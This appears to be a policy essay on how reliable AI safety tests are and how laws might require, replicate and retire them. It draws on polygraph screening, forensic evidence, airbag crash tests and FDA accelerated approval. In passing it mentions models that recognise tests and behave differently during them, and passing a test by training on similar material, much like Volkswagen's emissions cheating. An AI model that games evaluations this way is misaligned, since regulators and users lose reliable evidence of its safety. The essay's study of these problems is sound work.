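PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's science advisers, describes testimony by a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit that the unit made one error per 11 million cases. The figure was based on the FBI knowing of only one mistake in 11 million identifications, which assumed every mistake had been discovered. The FBI's own studies pointed to an error rate of about one in several hundred. A developer makes the same assumption if it calls its tests reliable because none of the models it cleared has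 caused a disaster.

A positive control is a model that testers know has a dangerous ability. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build positive controls but almost never report what share of them their tests catch. A few controls aren't enough to estimate this detection rate well. If a test catches four out of five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%, so a true rate of 40% can't be ruled out. If it catches 40 out of 50, the interval runs from about 66% to 90%, which rules out 40%. Even then, a model that a company has trained to be dangerous may be easier to catch than one that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

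Replicating the test can't show how many real models are dangerous, and that number strongly affects how often a flag is correct. If one of the 50 models were dangerous instead of five, only about 14% of flags would be correct, and if 25 were, about 89% would be. Two people who accept the same test and error rates can therefore still disagree about how likely a flagged model is to be dangerous.

### What a clean result proves

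Many safety tests consist of repeated attempts to make a model do something harmful. If the model does so with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it never does so in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result. For large n, this rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

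After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the upper limit is 0.57%. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials gives a limit that is a little too high for small samples. For ten trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. PCAST wanted juries to hear these upper limits, so an expert whose method made no errors in 100 tests would say that the error rate could be as high as 3%.

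A limit of 1% may still be far too high. If people made a million such requests a year, a model at that rate would comply with 10,000 of them. The true rate could also be zero, and the test can't distinguish that from 1%.

The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A model that refuses 300 harmful requests in English might comply in another language or after a long conversation. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages from chatbot users and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. But most of the real messages were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble what attackers would write.

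Test writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If 520 prompts came in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be about as informative as 153 independent prompts, and the limit would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Developers can also obscure what they counted. Anthropic reported in 2023 that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a figure closer to what a user would experience.

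The more often a dangerous model would misbehave, the more a clean result should change an official's mind. Suppose a dangerous model misbehaves in 1% of trials and an acceptable one in 0.5%, and an official thinks a model is equally likely to be either. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean trials reduce the probability of danger from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces it only to about 44%.

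The regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay would need 915 clean trials in the first case and 9,204 in the second. If a dangerous model misbehaved in only one trial in 10,000, the regulator would need about 92,000. For still rarer harms, Kaur concludes that no prompt set of a feasible size is enough and that developers should use other kinds of evidence instead. A law that permits release after a clean run of a few hundred prompts may make sense for common harms, such as insulting users, but such a run would provide very little evidence about a rare catastrophic harm.

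A test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. In an example with invented rates, Kaur imagines an expert whose campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then as informative as about 4,400 clean prompts in a test where harm is rare. If the expert could instead break 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one failure at the original rates. An official therefore needs to know how often attacks succeed against both dangerous and safe models, and developers that report only a single success rate leave out half of this information. A campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

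Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed, because developers have published few measurements. Those assumptions affect the sample sizes but not the 3/n limit.

### Lie detectors at the Energy Department

The US Congress once required polygraph testing by law, though the test was disputed, and then had to decide what to do when scientists found it inadequate. A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating during a series of yes-or-no questions. In 1998, intelligence suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from Energy Department laboratories. President Clinton ordered the department to improve its security and consider screening employees by polygraph, and in March 1999 it began testing about 800 people.

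Congress went much further that autumn, making the screening compulsory and extending it to 13,000 employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson replied in December that testing 800 would be enough, but Congress extended the requirement again the next year. Laboratory scientists kept objecting that the polygraph had no sound scientific basis. The department commissioned a review from the National Academy of Sciences in November 2000, and in December 2001 Congress ordered a new polygraph programme that would take the review's results into account.

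The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed 57 studies and concluded that polygraphs could detect lies about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening was harder because examiners had to ask vague questions, such as whether an employee had ever revealed classified information. The review found only one field study that directly measured accuracy in screening job applicants, and that study was flawed.

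Even a good test would have been a poor way to find so few spies. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies, and a polygraph more accurate than it thought realistic. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, and only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If examiners made the test harder to fail, only 39 loyal employees would fail, but eight of the ten spies would pass.

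Recalculating these figures with the simple statistical model the committee describes gives about 1,660 false alarms at the first setting and 40 at the second, close to the committee's 1,598 and 39. The second setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but clearing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly. The same polygraph would do much better with criminal suspects if half of them were guilty, and between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty.

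The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it in screening employees. If they used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to further investigation, not to action against the employee. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow up with a more accurate one, and no such test existed for detecting spies. The committee also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other security measures.

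In April 2003 the department at first proposed keeping the programme, and Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham cited the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. Most public comments were critical, as were senior senators from both parties. In September Abraham's deputy recommended cutting the number of people covered from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further and ended general screening without a specific cause. The department would still test some employees at random, and would test people after a particular incident, when a review of their files raised concerns about foreign connections, or when another agency required it. It expected to test 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2006–2007. Officials could not take action against employees or deny them access solely because of a polygraph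 result.

This took seven years from the first mandate and about four from the publication of the review. Many commenters on the rule wanted the Department of Energy to drop the polygraph altogether. The department could make the test less important, but it replied that the law didn't allow it to drop the test, because Congress had ordered a polygraph programme. The eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, still includes rules for these examinations.

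Supporters of the polygraph argued that, whether or not it was accurate, the prospect of a test might deter spies or prompt employees to admit to violations. A panel appointed by the House intelligence committee called it an essential part of the department's defences against spying, even though its results weren't definitive. The National Research Council committee agreed that deterrence and admissions were likely to some extent, but noted that they depended on people believing in the test. A required AI evaluation could similarly lead developers to train their models more carefully. But developers know much more about the weaknesses of their tests than most employees know about those of polygraphs, so the deterrent might not last.

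In some ways AI regulators have an easier job. They might examine a few dozen models instead of thousands of people, so they could investigate every one that is flagged. The share of dangerous models could also be much higher than one in 1,000. When a model does well on a virology exam, regulators can follow up with a laboratory trial of novices, which is slow but more accurate. They have no such follow-up test for a model that might act on its own initiative, so in that case they would be in much the same position as the Energy Department.

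### What courts ask of a scientific method

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court rejected the results of a lie detector that measured blood pressure, a forerunner of the polygraph, because specialists hadn't generally accepted it. General acceptance became the first widely used standard for scientific evidence in American courts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court replaced that standard in the federal courts and told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method was scientifically valid.

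Under *Daubert*, a judge ordinarily considers whether anyone has tested the method, whether scientists have reviewed and published it, how often it is wrong, whether standards control its use, and how widely scientists accept it. The judge weighs these factors together, so an expert may be able to present an unreplicated method if it is strong in other respects.

PCAST wanted a stricter test for forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, hairs and bitemarks. By 2016, DNA tests had cleared 342 convicted people, and about half of their cases had involved expert testimony that relied on poorly tested methods or made invalid claims of accuracy. PCAST called for a consistent procedure and for error rates measured on samples with known answers. It wanted the researchers to have no stake in the outcome and to fix their plans in advance. It also wanted several separate groups to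 reach similar conclusions, a condition that goes beyond the reproducibility standard in the European Code.

Prosecutors and police laboratories objected. Kaminar reports in a publication for Texas prosecutors that the Justice Department declined to adopt the recommendations, and that the FBI called the criteria "subjectively derived" and complained that PCAST had disregarded studies that met them. PCAST repeated in an addendum that the only way to establish the validity of a method that depends on human judgement is to measure how often examiners get the right answer.

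A judge applying *Daubert* might admit a written virology exam as evidence of what a model knows. The exam would do badly on error rates and scientific acceptance if it were offered as evidence that the model would help a novice make a weapon, and it would clearly fail PCAST's standard for that claim. The laboratory trial of novices is much better evidence, but it would also fail PCAST's standard because only one group has run it.

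That is a good reason to keep both out of a criminal trial, but a weaker reason for a regulator to ignore them. PCAST paid special attention to false positives because they can send innocent people to prison. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, then under the decision rule a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or 91%. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one, a regulator should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 1/11, or 9%.

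Known answers are also much easier to get in forensic science. For one study, the FBI gave 169 examiners a selection from 744 pairs of fingerprints and could check each answer. AI regulators have no comparable collection of models, and if they had to wait for one, they might get it only after several models had done serious harm. A regulator can also order safeguards for three months and then reconsider, whereas a jury has to choose between conviction and acquittal.

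These differences matter less as the consequences become more severe. A permanent ban could destroy a small company, and its owners would have a fair claim to some of the protection that courts give a defendant. They would probably sue, and a judge would ask about error rates anyway. A legislature could let officials order a short delay based on one credible result, but require error rates from at least two independent groups before a permanent ban. If the groups hadn't finished when the delay ran out, officials would have to allow the model's release with added safeguards or justify a longer delay with other evidence.

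## Writing a requirement that produces evidence and can be corrected

A law that requires a test changes the research on that test. It can fund studies that nobody would otherwise have run and give outsiders access to models. It also gives developers a reason to raise their scores by any means available, and evaluators a reason to defend the method they sell. Most evidence of these effects comes from other industries, because AI laws are too new to have produced much.

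### What a mandate does to the research behind it

The clearest benefit of such a requirement is extra studies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants some drugs early approval on condition that the manufacturer later runs a trial to confirm the benefit. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, found that trials had confirmed the benefit for 60% of these approvals and were still under way for 26%, and that 14% had been withdrawn. A company that already sells a drug has little to gain from testing it again, so many of these trials probably wouldn't have happened without the legal duty.

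No similar evidence exists for AI yet. The European Code's commitment to use outside evaluators is recent, and nobody seems to have measured whether outsiders now repeat more tests. A duty to report also doesn't guarantee comparable data. For example, Chinese providers all report a pass rate, but each writes its own questions.

Companies may also learn to pass a test without removing the danger. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads, which the official test didn't do. An AI developer could get a similar result without cheating,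 by training a model on material that resembles the required test.

A mandate could discourage developers from investigating odd results, because they may then have to report them. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* contains a hint of something similar. Of 86 required trials, nine failed to verify that the drug worked. Four of those nine had published results, compared with 52 of the other 77, though nine trials are too few to prove a pattern.

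The evidence that evaluators respond to who pays them is stronger. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with several hundred factories. A randomly chosen group was assigned auditors who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI evaluator that owns a test also has an interest in keeping that test in the law, but no one has studied this yet.

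### Airbags and the dummy the size of an average man

The history of American airbags shows how a required test can work for the people it covers and endanger those it leaves out. In 1984, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, issued a rule requiring new cars to protect people in the front seats automatically, with airbags or self-fastening belts. In the test, a car carrying dummies the size of an average man hit a rigid barrier at up to 30 miles per hour. For cars with airbags, the forces on the dummies' heads and chests had to stay within set limits both with and without seat belts. The unbelted test made sense because only 14% of drivers wore a belt in 1983.

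An airbag has to fill very quickly to stop an unbelted man at that speed, so it can kill a child whose head is close to it when it opens. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) reports that, by 15 February 1997, airbags were known to have killed 38 children, two adult passengers and 21 drivers. The children died in crashes at fairly low speeds. The infants were in rear-facing seats, and most of the older children were unbelted and slid forward when the driver braked. Ten of the 21 drivers were five feet two inches or shorter.

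By then airbags had saved an estimated 1,828 people, but only 189 of them were passengers. Passenger airbags had therefore caused about one known death for every five lives they saved, which the overall figure did not show.

The number of people killed by airbags kept rising for years because older cars stayed on the road. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) gives 158 confirmed deaths by April 2000, including 92 children. A decade later, NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* put the total since 1990 at more than 290, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before 1998. It also estimated that airbags had saved 27,022 people by July 2008, or roughly 90 for each person they killed.

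Congress made airbags compulsory in a 1991 statute, but the statute doesn't explain the deaths well, because many of the dangerous airbags were in cars it didn't yet cover. It applied to 95% of each company's new cars from September 1996, all new cars a year later and all light trucks from September 1998. NHTSA had confirmed the first airbag death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. Manufacturers were already putting airbags in many cars because customers wanted them, and the agency's own rules had rewarded them for it. Some companies may still have moved faster because they knew the deadline was coming.

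The statute also left the force of an airbag to the agency's test and the manufacturers' designs. NHTSA points out that its rules let companies fold the bag differently, mount it further from the driver or use an inflator with two levels of force. By 1981, an NHTSA contractor had successfully tested two-level inflators to protect children, but companies mostly didn't adopt them until the late 1990s.

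The agency has an obvious stake in this account, and its own actions count against part of it. It had to relax the test in 1997 so that companies could weaken their airbags quickly, which suggests the test had favoured forceful ones. The NTSB, the federal accident investigation board, had concluded in September 1996 that the test didn't adequately represent real crashes, partly because it ignored belted children and people sitting too close to the airbag.

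The most reasonable conclusion is that the agency's test encouraged forceful airbags and did not require anyone to check how they affected children. Manufacturers were slow to use the gentler designs available to them, and Congress then extended the requirement to every car. The danger was also foreseeable, since the Department of Transportation had admitted in its 1984 rule that it couldn't be certain that airbags "will never cause injury or death to a child".

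Once NHTSA decided to correct the test, it moved quickly, proposing a change on 6 January 1997 and putting it into force 72 days later, on 19 March. The change let manufacturers use a sled test, which reproduces the forces of a standard crash without crashing a car. The Center for Auto Safety and a group of parents objected that such a lenient test would lead to more adult deaths. But NHTSA found in early data that the redesigned airbags seemed to protect people about as well as the old ones. It also found that the rate of deaths caused by airbags was 66% lower in 1998 models than in 1996 and 1997 models over their first 27 months.

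The redesign accounts for only part of the improvement. In crash records from three states, the share of children up to age three riding in front fell from 26% in 1995 to 8% in 2001, after a large campaign to move them to the back seat.

The 2000 rule added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a baby, and required tests of the harm an airbag could do to them. NHTSA was unsure how fast the crash test with unbelted dummies should be. It chose the lower of two proposed speeds, 25 miles per hour, called that part of the rule interim and planned to collect data for several years before making a final decision. In 2008 it confirmed a single airbag death. An AI regulator could likewise make testing a firm duty while keeping the pass mark provisional.

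### Drugs approved before the proof

In the airbag case, nobody had a legal duty to find out whether the test was missing something. The FDA's accelerated approval procedure includes such a duty. The procedure began in 1992, after people with AIDS had died waiting for drugs to complete long trials. The FDA may approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as living longer. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires only that the surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The manufacturer usually has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

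Patients have gained a lot from accelerated approval. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient on average.

But many companies didn't finish their trials on time. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* counted 278 approvals by the end of 2021, of which 104 still had incomplete trials. Thirty-five of the 104, or 34%, had at least one trial past its original deadline, and four had trials between five and 12 years late. The 34% figure understates how often trials run late, because many of the other trials weren't due yet. The medical news site HCPLive describes a study of 100 trials that were completed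 or due by September 2021, of which 54 were late.

A manufacturer can sell its drug until the trial is over, so it loses little by being slow. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Patients also have less reason to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor.

Failure didn't always lead to withdrawal either. For cancer, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit* that 15 of 66 approved uses since 2009 had been withdrawn because the drug proved no better than standard care. For other diseases, the nine failed trials mentioned above concerned eight uses. Only one of these was withdrawn because of a failed trial, more than 11 years after approval, although other trials later confirmed the benefit for three.

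Some confirmatory trials couldn't have confirmed much because they used a surrogate again. This was true of every confirmatory trial for 23 of the 38 drugs in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*. A second surrogate result can support the first, but it doesn't show that patients live longer or feel better. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found a significant effect on survival in only 34 of 102 confirmatory trials. That figure somewhat understates the drugs' benefit, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse.

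Congress reformed the procedure in late 2022, after the FDA approved Aduhelm, an expensive Alzheimer's drug that its advisers had voted against. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. It must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, and these may include a target completion date. It can also withdraw a drug by a faster procedure. A companion section of the U.S. Code requires companies to report their progress every 180 days and the FDA to publish what they report.

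The reform seems to have helped, though it is hard to say how much. The first contested withdrawal under the new powers took seven months, compared with 11 and 30 months for the two earlier ones. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 25 cancer uses withdrawn since 2021, compared with six between 1999 and 2021, but the FDA had started removing more drugs before Congress acted. Delays persist. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* found that 18 of 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had missed their deadline.

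The rule on starting early has the best evidence. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* reports FDA figures for cancer drugs. The drugs took an average of three years to reach full approval if the confirmatory trial was already running at first approval, and 4.9 years if it started later. Companies that start early may also have more money or better drugs, so the rule might save less than this difference of about two years.

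### What a confirmatory study of an AI test would be

A model's score on a virology exam is a surrogate for what people could do with the model. A confirmatory study would have to show that differences in models' scores predict differences in what novices using those models achieve in a laboratory, which is a closer proxy for the danger.

The published trial of novices can't show whether their success rises with a model's exam score, because it compared a group of similar models with the internet alone. To test this, researchers would need to randomly assign novices to the internet alone or to one of several models with very different exam scores.

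They would also need to change a score deliberately. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that a surrogate must predict how the outcome changes after treatment, not just correlate with the outcome. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data and the model's exam score falls by half. If novices do just as well with the new model as with the old one, a low score is no evidence of safety, even if scores and novices' success had risen together across other models.

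Such a study would need about 200 people in each group, more than two and a half times as many as in the first trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%. Comparing three models with the internet alone would take 800 people and about $10 million at the first trial's cost per participant. That sum is about 1% of the AI spending that would bring a company into the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, and several companies could share the cost. Counting the steps that people complete, instead of only finished projects, would allow a smaller study but add another proxy.

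Developers would replace the models before the study ended, so its purpose would be to learn how scores relate to success in later models too. Officials would need to check this relationship again when models start helping people in a new way, for instance by watching them through a camera as they work.

For a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, researchers could compare tests with monitored use inside the developer's company. If they found one serious violation of instructions per 1,000 tasks in the test and ten per 1,000 in the company's logs, the test would be failing to predict how the model behaves in use. This comparison works only for fairly common misbehaviour, because the logs would probably contain no disasters.

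Drug companies have a reason to finish their studies because they want full approval. Possibly no one will want to finish a study of an AI test, because the results could hurt the developer whose model passed, the company that sells the test, and the official who chose it. The law therefore has to create an incentive to finish.

### Who chooses the test

Naming a test in a statute gives developers certainty and prevents an agency from quietly weakening the test. But then only the legislature can remove it, which is why the Energy Department couldn't drop the polygraph. NHTSA could replace its crash test in 72 days because Congress had required airbags and left the choice of test to the agency.

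Agencies can also use their discretion badly. In 2016 the FDA considered a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in which patients lack the muscle protein dystrophin. Key staff members thought the drug would have to raise dystrophin to at least 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. The FDA approved it even though it achieved less than 1%. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, the company still sells the drug without having confirmed its benefit. A statute can reduce this risk by naming the danger the test must detect and requiring the agency to publish its reasons and its scientists' objections.

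Leaving the method to standards bodies can also leave companies with a legal duty and no method for meeting it. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, so companies were nearing the August 2026 start of their duties without the standards meant to explain how to comply. An amending law postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The National Law Review reported that this law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were originally due to begin. Many companies had already wanted a delay, so the missing standards may not have been the only reason for it.

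The European duties on general-purpose models began on time, partly because developers could follow the Code of Practice while they waited for standards. A law that delegates the choice of a test to an agency should therefore include a fallback. For example, if the agency has not approved a test by the deadline, the law could require developers to run their own and publish the method.

### Outside standards and equivalent methods

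An agency may want its rule to cite a standard that another body maintains, such as the best-practice guide from the network of government institutes. If the rule cites one edition, everybody knows what the law requires, and American federal agencies generally have to cite a particular edition for this reason. But the requirement goes out of date when the edition does. If the rule cites the latest version, the law keeps up with the science, but the outside body can change a legal duty without answering to voters, and companies with experts on its committees can influence what they will have to do. An agency could cite a fixed edition and be required to decide, within 90 days of a new one, whether to adopt it.

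A law can also allow alternatives that work as well as the test it lists. The Environmental Protection Agency lets states measure air pollution with alternatives to its reference method once side-by-side tests show similar results. Accepting alternatives encourages people to invent better tests, and it makes a bad listed test easier to replace because an alternative is already in use.

Developers may pick the most lenient method. NHTSA described the sled test as cheaper and easier than the barrier crash but also less stringent, so it was a useful stopgap, not an equivalent. For AI, evaluators who want a new method accepted could run it and the listed method on the same models, including some in which the agency had planted dangerous abilities. The agency would accept the new method only if it detected at least as many of those abilities as the listed one.

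### Deadlines, trial periods and expiry dates

A legal duty to replicate a test won't work without funding and a set date. The drug cases suggest that the study should start before the test takes effect and that the public should see regular progress reports. The developer shouldn't choose the researchers, as the Gujarat experiment showed. A levy on large developers could pay for the study, and the agency could select the teams. Companies would object to paying for research that might lead to stricter rules, but the research could also free them from a useless test.

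The first year or so could be a trial period in which a bad score brings no penalty. Developers would have less reason to hide results, and officials could learn how much laboratories disagree before wrong scores can lead to penalties. But a dangerous model might be released during that period, and companies may lobby to extend it. The law should punish developers from the start for skipping the test or concealing results, and let officials stop a release in an emergency if there is strong evidence of danger.

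An expiry date deals with lock-in by making removal the default, but it also means a valid test can lapse. In the earlier worked example, the loss from letting a valid test lapse for one year is 80, slightly more than the loss from keeping an invalid one for two and a half years. That is a reason to let the agency renew a test on published evidence instead of requiring a new act of the legislature, which might be deadlocked. An expiry date also doesn't guarantee removal, because the legislature can override it. NHTSA's sled test was due to end in September 2001, but in 1998 Congress ordered that it remain until the agency's next rule changed it.

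If the law requires a replication study and lets a test expire unless that study supports it, a developer that dislikes the test can get rid of it by delaying the study, for instance by arguing over access for two years. Any delay that a developer causes should therefore postpone the test's expiry date.

### Access for researchers and immunity for developers

In the 1990s, anyone with enough money could buy a car and crash-test it. A Canadian official told the NTSB that his country's tests with a dummy the size of a small woman had suggested a risk of serious neck injury, even for people wearing belts. The American test used a dummy the size of an average man, so it could not have found this risk. Outsiders can't buy a frontier model with its filters removed, so they can run their own tests on one only if the law gives them access.

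Developers can reasonably object that each additional team with access increases the risk that someone will steal a model or leak dangerous material. A legislature can limit the most sensitive access to approved teams in secure facilities. It can also require developers to keep a copy of each tested version for a few years.

Some developers will ask for protection from lawsuits if their models pass. The argument is that companies will test more willingly, and spend more on passing, if a pass brings some certainty. But if the test hasn't been replicated, the protection would make it harder for an injured person to get compensation when the test is wrong, and would remove one of the developer's main reasons to look for dangers the test misses.

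The law should be explicit on this point. Under American car safety law, meeting a federal standard doesn't exempt a manufacturer from ordinary liability. But in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. It held that regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between kinds of restraint under the 1984 rule, and that the lawsuit conflicted with that policy. A company that had picked one of several approved AI tests might make the same argument.

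### Competing verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers to use their own methods, so the law would not have to choose a test. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, argues that writing perfect rules and keeping them fixed won't work for a technology that changes so fast. It wants verifiers to compete and the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work "does not hold up in the field".

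Competition between verifiers makes a bad method easier to drop, but the verifiers would need the developers they judge as customers, even though Fathom itself doesn't take donations from AI companies. Even if fees can't depend on the result, a developer can hire a different verifier next time. A verifier that has spent years on one method also has little reason to publish evidence against it.

Real-world outcomes are also slow to expose a verifier that is bad at assessing catastrophic risk. If a careless verifier has five clients, each with a 1% chance of a disaster every year, there is about a 78% chance that its record will still look perfect after five years. The government would need other checks, such as testing verifiers on models with planted abilities, having a second verifier repeat some assessments, and assigning verifiers to developers. Assigning them would remove much of the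 competition for clients, but verifiers could still compete for licences.

### A model clause

A legislature could put most of these choices into a clause like this one, provided the law already defines the models and dangers it covers.

1. Before releasing a covered model, a developer must run the test that the agency has listed for each danger. It must report its method, all its results and the known weaknesses of the test.
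2. A developer may use another method if blind trials on the same models have shown the agency that it detects the danger at least as well.
3. During the first year, nobody may penalise a developer or restrict a model because of a score alone, but the agency may act on strong evidence of imminent catastrophe. Penalties for skipping a test, altering it or hiding a result apply from the first day.
4. Before the duty begins, at least two teams with no stake in the test must have started to study whether its scores predict the danger. The agency chooses the teams and pays them from a levy on covered developers. They publish their progress every six months and their results within two years.
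5. Developers must give these teams secure access to the models they need, without safeguards where necessary, and keep each tested version for three years.
6. The agency may replace a test after 60 days of public comment. It may suspend one at once if running it puts people at risk.
7. After three years, no score may restrict a model unless the agency has published evidence that the test predicts the danger. The duty to test and report continues. If a developer delays the study, the three years grow by the length of the delay.
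8. A pass doesn't prove that a model is safe and is no defence to a legal claim.

The periods are judgement calls, and some tests will need different ones. A written exam might stop being useful before the study ended, so the agency would have to replace its questions under the sixth rule while the teams studied whether exams of that kind predict anything. The clause also works only if the agency wants it to. An unwilling agency could list an easy test and choose weak teams, although it would have to do so in public.

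### Signs that a requirement is failing

An official can watch for four signs without waiting for the study. Each may have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Every model passes | Developers have made their models safer | Whether evaluators catch planted dangerous abilities when they don't know which models have them |
| Scores look good while incidents rise | More people are using the models | Incidents per user or per task, and whether the test covers the people and situations involved |
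| Laboratories disagree | They tested different versions or settings | Whether they still disagree on one version under one protocol |
| Nobody has tried to replicate the test | The test is new | Whether any team asked for access or money, and what answer it got |

An unbroken run of passes can reveal a problem with the test. In the earlier example of 50 models, the test wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones, so even if all 50 were safe, the chance of every one passing would be only about 0.5%. An official who saw 50 passes should conclude that the test flags models far less often than its designers claimed, and find out whether it still catches dangerous ones.

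The second sign appeared with airbags. Cars kept passing the crash test while the number of children killed by airbags rose from one in 1993 to 38 by early 1997. NHTSA found the pattern because its investigators examined individual crashes and recorded where each child had been sitting. A count of deaths alone would have shown airbags saving far more people than they killed. Reports of AI incidents need similar detail, including the model version, the safeguards that were on and the model's score on the required test.

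If laboratories using the same version and protocol still get results on opposite sides of the pass mark, the agency should stop attaching consequences to the mark until it knows why. The last sign is the easiest to check because an official needs no scientific training to see whether anyone has registered a replication. If nobody has after a year, the official should ask research teams what deterred them, starting with the terms of access and the funding.
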